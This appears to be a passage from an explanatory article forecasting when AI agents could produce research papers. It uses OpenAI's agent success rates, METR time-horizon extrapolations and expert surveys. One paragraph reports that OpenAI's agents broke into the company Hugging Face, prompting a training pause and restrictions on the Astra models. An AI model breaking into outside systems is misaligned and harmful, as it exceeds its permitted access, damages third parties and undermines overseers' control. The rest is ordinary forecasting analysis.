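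- An AI classifier looked at agents' sessions and judged whether they had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July.
- Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

As eWeek notes, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends all night on a bug it can't fix still adds to the total.

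The interventions make the milestone weaker evidence for the forecast, though they don't contradict OpenAI's claim, because its definition includes human direction and human interns need help too. An agent that needs one correction per working day would need dozens over a months-long project. OpenAI also says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

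In November, an update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents finish tasks on their own:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If the figures are comparable, the length of tasks agents could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. But researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the mix of tasks may have changed.

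Success rates varied a lot with the kind of work. OpenAI reports 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. In broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These figures don't quite match the usual view that agents are good at code and bad at everything else. Some of the code may be difficult because it has to work inside a large, unusual system.

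OpenAI also asked its researchers where the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come from. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas. Some in pre-training had developed solutions together with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Staff generally thought they were still better than the models at choosing promising directions, though one doubted this would last long.

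OpenAI's second deadline is March 2028, for an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Even OpenAI, which has every reason to be optimistic, isn't aiming for this in 2027. Writing one paper is a smaller job, so the target doesn't rule out good papers that year.

Safety problems could delay the target. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. In August, it restricted work on its Astra models, and their share of the computing power in the training workloads it tracks fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, so restricting one model slows research less than the drop suggests.

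### Extrapolating from time horizons

Time horizons offer a simple way to estimate when a system could do enough work for a whole paper. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait is

*doubling time × log₂(length of the project ÷ current horizon)*

METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 50% success to be at least 16 hours. If a paper takes 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, the horizon would have to double about five times from 16 hours to reach that length.

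Estimates of the doubling time vary with the period and the method. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days since 2024. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and AI Futures, a group that forecasts AI progress, are around four months. Yamada and colleagues use METR's older estimate of seven months.

The next table also includes a 100-hour project. Researchers in the second Stanford study each spent at least about that long turning an idea they were given into a four-page paper.

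| Doubling time | 100-hour project | 500-hour project |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | November 2026 | Mid-2027 |
| 4 months | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 7 months | Autumn 2027 | Early 2029 |

The guess of 500 hours affects the forecast less than the doubling time does. If a paper takes 1,000 hours instead, that adds only one doubling, or three to seven months. But the gap between a doubling time of 89 days and one of seven months accumulates over all five doublings.

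On this calculation, 2027 looks like a reasonable guess for a 500-hour paper unless progress returns to its earlier, slower rate. But the calculation has several problems.

### Problems with the extrapolation

A model fails about half the time on tasks as long as its horizon. A researcher would probably want a higher success rate, and Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was only about 3.1 hours. Reaching 500 hours from there takes 7.3 doublings, which moves the date to the end of 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, to the second half of 2028 if it doubles every four months, and to mid-2030 if it doubles every seven months.

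The starting point is also uncertain. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks don't test such long work well. The true figure for Mythos Preview could be higher, which would make all the projected dates earlier. Every later step of the extrapolation is also outside the range METR can measure.

More importantly, METR's tasks are more clearly defined than research, because METR needs tasks with a clear end point that it can score consistently. In OpenAI's November figures, which come from real work inside a company, agents completed a little under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own by October. That suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours, compared with at least 16 hours on METR's tasks for a model tested seven months earlier.

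Part of this gap may come from how the two organisations measure success. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge success and estimates how long a person would take, and its researchers often give agents tasks that depend on internal systems. But if three hours is the right starting point for real research work, the extrapolated dates for a 500-hour paper become:

| Doubling time | Starting from 16 hours in March 2026 | Starting from 3 hours in October 2026 |
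|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Mid-2027 | August 2028 |
| 4 months | Late 2027 | Spring 2029 |
| 7 months | Early 2029 | Early 2031 |

A different problem is that AI systems wrote complete papers long before their horizons approached 500 hours. METR's January table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, a horizon of one hour. The AI Scientist wrote the LSTM study around then. Its scaffold divided the project into short steps, so no single call to a model had to handle all of it.

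The extrapolation therefore gives a date that is several years too late if "producing a paper" means producing a complete manuscript, but that could be too early if it means giving a good answer to a researcher's question. The shadow-evaluation papers failed mainly because of weak research judgement. A longer horizon on software tasks would help only if the same model improvements also led to better judgement.

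### Do newer models write better papers?

Yamada and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with a range of models and had their automated reviewer score the resulting papers. Models released later produced higher-scoring papers (p < 0.00001). On average, papers from the most recent models they tried came close to borderline acceptance at a workshop.

Yamada and colleagues take this trend as a strong sign that future versions will be much more capable. The direction seems right, but the p-value only shows that there is a trend, not how long it will take to reach a particular standard. The reviewer is also lenient, so "borderline for a workshop" is not a high score. They acknowledge that some weaknesses of AI systems, such as being confidently wrong, have been surprisingly hard to fix.

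It would be more useful to know how human experts' scores change as models improve. Researchers could find out by repeating the shadow evaluations with each new generation of models, using the same kind of question and graders.

### Why sceptics expect it to take longer

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by members of the shadow evaluations team, argues that recent benchmarks have encouraged people to think automated AI research is close. The benchmarks test tasks whose success is easy to verify, so they leave out open-ended research.

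This is a good objection to extrapolating from benchmark scores, and it fits OpenAI's account of where the ideas for its recent models came from. It is less convincing as a prediction about 2027, because the tests used models from the first half of 2026 and the essay claims only that agents can't *yet* do this work. AI systems' results on open mathematical problems also suggest that some skills transfer from tasks with checkable answers.

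In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on what evidence would change forecasters' minds. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times faster for a two-year period before 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

They then answered again, supposing that AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters rose to 18%, while the experts barely moved, at 20.5%. Neither group thought that beating people on RE-Bench's day-long problems would tell them much, because many already expected that by 2027. (On Metaculus, 64 forecasters put a RE-Bench score of 1.5, slightly above the average of the best human scores, at October 2027.)

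With only 18 participants, the exact numbers are not very reliable. But the superforecasters' answers suggest that a convincing month-long project would be more informative than another high benchmark score. The shadow evaluations are the closest anyone has come to testing AI on such a project.
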